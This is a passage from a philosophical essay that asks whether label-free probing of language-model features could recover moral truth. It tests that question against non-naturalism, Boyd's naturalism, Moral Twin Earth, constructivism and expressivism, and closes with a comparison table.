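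Realists can reply that we rely on our eyes when we investigate whether eyesight is reliable, and nobody thinks this discredits eyesight. Horn answers that the best explanation of how eyesight evolved implies that it is roughly accurate, since misperceiving predators was dangerous, whereas the best explanation of moral judgment leaves open whether it is accurate. Lutz argues in *The Reliability Challenge in Moral Epistemology* that knowledge requires the fact to help explain the belief, which non-natural facts can't do. He thinks that explaining why moral beliefs match moral facts is the wrong test.

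Suppose that Enoch is right all the same, and that pooled human opinion matches the moral truth on 90% of questions. Suppose also that a readout matches human opinion on 95% of questions, and that its copying errors are no more common where opinion is right than where it is wrong. The readout is then right on

$$0.95 \times 0.90 + 0.05 \times 0.10 = 0.86$$

of the questions. More accurate copying would raise this to 90% at most. On the tenth of questions where people are wrong, the readout is right only 5% of the time, when it happens to miscopy them. Its reliability is inherited, and it fails almost exactly where a search for moral truth would be worth having.

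Reasoning can sometimes do better than copying majority opinion. If majority opinion has a 95% chance of being right about each of two premises, and a conclusion follows from them, the conclusion has at least a 90% chance of being true, even if most people reject it. In the case of Ana, Ben and Carla, a search that enforced the inference could then correct the majority about meat. But the researcher would first have to know that people judge the premises more reliably than the conclusion. If moral facts cause nothing, no amount of text can provide that information or the 95% figure.

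### Moral facts as natural facts

Harman did not claim that his argument alone shows there are no moral facts. Facts about the average American never explain what we observe about a particular American, but we can still have evidence for them, because they consist of facts about individuals. Naturalists think that moral facts similarly consist of ordinary facts, perhaps very complicated ones, with causes and effects.

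Richard Boyd proposed in 1988 that "good" refers to whatever property causally regulates our use of the word. Roughly, this means that causal processes tend, over time, to make what people say using "good" approximately true of that property. He thought the property was a cluster of things that meet human needs, such as friendship and cooperation, and that tend to support one another. His position is a form of Cornell realism, which *From the Location Problem of Normativity* describes as naturalist but non-reductive, and based on an analogy between ethics and natural science.

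The word "gold" shows how regulation lets the majority be wrong. In 1578 the explorer Martin Frobisher brought more than a thousand tons of ore back to England from the Canadian Arctic. His backers believed it contained gold, but the smelters got nothing of value out of it. Because the metal regulated the use of the word, people withdrew the claim when the ore failed, and "gold" did not come to mean whatever Frobisher's backers called gold.

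If wrongness is like gold, a researcher could identify a feature for it without relying on anyone's moral judgments for labels. She would first study which discoveries have led people to start or stop calling things wrong, and work out which natural property explains those changes. She would then look for a feature that tracks this property, using measurements of the property as labels. Jayabahu could tell the truth from the prescribed answer because a program had set the secret value, and the natural property would serve the same purpose here.

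The property is hard to find. Suffering probably regulates the use of "wrong", but so do the breakdown of trust and the disapproval of powerful people. These usually occur together, and when they don't, the evidence is ambiguous. Suppose a man breaks a promise to his dying father that nobody else heard. No one suffers and no one trusts him less, but most people would still call it wrong. Either "wrong" refers to more than suffering and trust, or most people are making a mistake, as Frobisher's backers did. Boyd's account allows for both possibilities.

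### Moral Twin Earth

Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons objected to Boyd's account in the early 1990s with a thought experiment they called Moral Twin Earth. They adapted it from Hilary Putnam, who had imagined a planet just like ours except that the liquid in its lakes, which its people call "water", is a substance called XYZ instead of H₂O. When we say that water is H₂O and they say that water is XYZ, we aren't disagreeing, because our word and theirs refer to different liquids.

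Horgan and Timmons imagine a Twin Earth where a different property regulates the use of moral words. Suppose that a theory based on consequences describes the property that regulates "right" on Earth, while a theory based on duties describes the one on Twin Earth, perhaps because the Twins feel guilt more readily and sympathy less. An Earthling says that it is right to kill one patient for organs that would save five, and a Twin says that it isn't. On Boyd's account both statements can be true, since the speakers are talking about different properties. But most people feel that the speakers disagree and can't both be correct. Horgan and Timmons conclude that what regulates the use of moral words doesn't determine what they refer to.

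This is also an objection to using causes to identify a feature. Suppose researchers train one model on Earth's writing and another on Twin Earth's, then apply the same causal method to both. In each model they find the property that regulates the use of "right" on that planet, so both searches succeed by the method's own standard. But the two readouts give opposite verdicts on killing the patient. On the causal account, these verdicts conflict no more than "water is H₂O" said on Earth and "water is XYZ" said on Twin Earth, though they presumably do disagree about whether to kill the patient.

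Athenian and modern texts could differ in the same way, if the property that regulated "just" in Athens gave no weight to slaves. Street describes two communities whose attitudes link "good" to different natural properties, and concludes that they would be talking past each other. She doesn't count a view with this result as realism, because neither community could accuse the other of a mistake. In 1912, G. E. Moore made a related objection to relativism, the view that moral claims are true or false only relative to a society. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it, two people who each describe only their own society's norms have nothing to disagree about. For a relativist who accepts this result, the search is easy, because any accurate readout of a society's norms gives the moral truth for that society. On this view, Alizadeh and colleagues came close to finding it for the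 people who labelled their data.

One reply on Boyd's behalf draws on Charles Stevenson's point that people can disagree in attitude without contradicting each other. The Earthling wants the patient killed, the Twin wants him spared, and they can't both get what they want. This may explain why the case feels like a disagreement, but it gives the researchers no reason to prefer either readout.

A more useful reply is that one property may be a better thing to talk about than the other. *Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026) quotes Timothy Williamson's suggestion that two such groups could still dispute whose distinction is more natural, meaning closer to the real divisions in the world. People who count whales as fish and people who don't may each use "fish" correctly in their own language, but the second group's classification fits the animals' ancestry better. A search could then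 prefer the more natural of two moral features, but somebody would have to decide how to measure naturalness, and a measure that rewarded simplicity would tend to favour utilitarianism. Utilitarians and their critics dispute whether simplicity is a sign of truth in ethics.

### Truth as the outcome of reflection

Constructivists think that moral truth depends on what people would judge under suitable conditions. On one view Street describes, something is a reason for a person if that person would judge it to be one in reflective equilibrium. People can be wrong about their reasons now, since they may not have reflected enough, but they can't be wrong about everything after ideal reflection. Peter Railton gave a similar account of what is good for an individual, which Street summarises as what that person would want to want with full information. Ideal-observer theories, such as Roderick Firth's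 from 1952, replace the person with an imaginary judge who is impartial and calm and knows all the relevant facts.

On these views, the search is for a prediction of what people would conclude on reflection. If $V(a, C)$ is the verdict that a person $a$ would reach under conditions $C$, the readout should report $V(a, C)$. Christiano and colleagues regard the human simulator as a failure, but here it is the right kind of readout, provided that it simulates people who have thought the question through. Informed majority opinion is also no longer an alternative to the truth, at least if the majority would all reach the same verdict.

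Reflection also leaves evidence, unlike non-natural facts. People write memoirs about losing their faith, and appeal courts explain why they overturned earlier judgments. Researchers could collect more evidence by asking 500 people whether it is wrong to boil lobsters alive, giving them the research on pain in crustaceans and several weeks to discuss it, and then asking again. A label-free readout that matched the second set of answers better than the first would be tracking reflection to some extent, and the researchers could learn this without deciding for themselves whether boiling lobsters is wrong. But they would have to choose what the participants read, and a few weeks of discussion would leave the participants far from fully informed.

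There may also be no single answer. In a 2009 paper, Street discusses agents whose values are fully coherent but very strange. One is a version of the Roman emperor Caligula who wants above all to make other people suffer, and would still want this after reflection. She accepts that he has reason to torture people. If so, $V(a, C)$ depends on $a$, and any report of the moral truth must specify the agent. The problem might be mild among human beings, because our shared evolutionary history gave us similar starting points. But suppose that 70% of people would end up condemning meat-eating and 30% would end up accepting it. A score of 0.7 would then describe a permanent split, and the confidence term in the CCS loss would obscure it by pushing the score toward 0 or 1.

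Ideal-observer theorists try to avoid this by specifying the judge more fully, but two calm and impartial observers with all the facts might still disagree about killing one patient to save five. Adding conditions until they agree risks including the verdict in the description of the judge. Even requiring impartiality excludes a serious moral view, that parents should put their own children first, unless the theory explains how an impartial judge could approve of parents doing so.

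Some constructivists think Caligula is not really coherent. Christine Korsgaard, who follows Kant, argues that anyone who values anything is committed to valuing humanity, in other people as well as in herself. If she is right, a tyrant who wants others to suffer contradicts himself in his choices and actions, so a demand for consistency could exclude him. Among these positions, hers gives label-free methods the most hope, because moral truth would follow from consistency alone. The proofs about CCS don't rule this out, since they concern contradictions between statements, not contradictions in the will. But nobody has found a version of the argument that most philosophers accept, so researchers couldn't yet write it into a loss function.

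### Judgments that express attitudes

Expressivists think that calling an act wrong expresses disapproval of it rather than describing it. Harman calls this kind of view moderate nihilism. On that view, moral judgments can no more explain our observations than exclaiming "Alas!" or ordering someone to close the door could. Extreme nihilism, which is close to the error theory, holds that morality is an illusion, so a search could find only people's beliefs.

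Moral sentences can be used in logical arguments, which poses a problem for expressivists. Peter Geach pointed out in the 1960s that people use moral words in sentences that express no approval or disapproval. Someone can say "If it is wrong to read your sister's diary, it is wrong to pay your brother to read it" without disapproving of either act. Yet together with "It is wrong to read your sister's diary", that sentence implies that paying your brother to read it is wrong. Expressivists such as Simon Blackburn and Allan Gibbard have tried to explain this in terms of attitudes. Roughly, somebody who accepts both sentences but doesn't mind paying the brother has conflicting attitudes. Expressivists can also call moral judgments true if they accept a deflationary account of truth, on which "It is true that lying is wrong" adds nothing to "Lying is wrong".

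If expressivists are right that moral judgments express attitudes rather than describe facts, a set of moral verdicts can satisfy every logical rule without corresponding to any fact. A probe could reach zero loss on "Lying is wrong" and "Lying is not wrong" because people who disapprove of lying don't also tolerate it. Consistency would then be a sign of orderly attitudes. Asking which consistent readout is true would amount to asking which attitudes to have, and a researcher can answer that only by making moral judgments herself. Anchors would no longer be a poor substitute for independent labels, because there would be no independent labels. She could still sincerely say that the majority is wrong about eating meat.

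Expressivism also affects which features of a model could count as its moral judgments. If judging an act wrong involves some motivation against it, a feature that has no effect on the model's choices represents at most what other people call wrong. Guiding behaviour would then be part of what it means to make a moral judgment. This requirement looks too strict to anyone who believes in amoralists, people who judge acts wrong but have no motivation to avoid them.

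### The positions compared

| Position | What a successful readout would track | Could data identify it? | Effect on the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error theory | nothing, since no act is right or wrong | no | hopeless |
| Non-naturalism | facts that cause nothing | no; at best the readout inherits the reliability of human opinion | hopeless where opinion is wrong |
| Naturalism | the natural property that "wrong" refers to | yes, if a single property regulates the word | hard |
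| Kantian constructivism | what every consistent agent must accept | yes, if the argument works | hard |
| Relativism | the norms of a named society | yes, with surveys | becomes a description of norms |
| Street's constructivism | what a given person would judge after reflection | partly, by watching people reflect | becomes a prediction for each person |
| Ideal-observer theory | what a fully informed, impartial judge would approve of | partly, since nobody meets the conditions | becomes a prediction about an imaginary judge |
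| Expressivism | no further fact | no | becomes a choice of attitudes |

For non-naturalists, the search is "hopeless" as a way to discover moral truths. A readout that was right wherever people are right couldn't correct human labellers' errors, but it could still be useful, for example to someone who wanted an assistant that behaves decently in ordinary situations.

The search can't show which row of the table is correct. ICM closely matches the crowd's judgments, but an error theorist, a naturalist and an expressivist would all expect that from a model that has learned people's beliefs. The reflection experiment is more informative on some rows than on others. If the lobster discussions moved most people in one direction and the readout had predicted it, a constructivist would have evidence that the method works, but a non-naturalist would have evidence only about people, unless she had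 a reason to think that reflection brings them closer to the truth.
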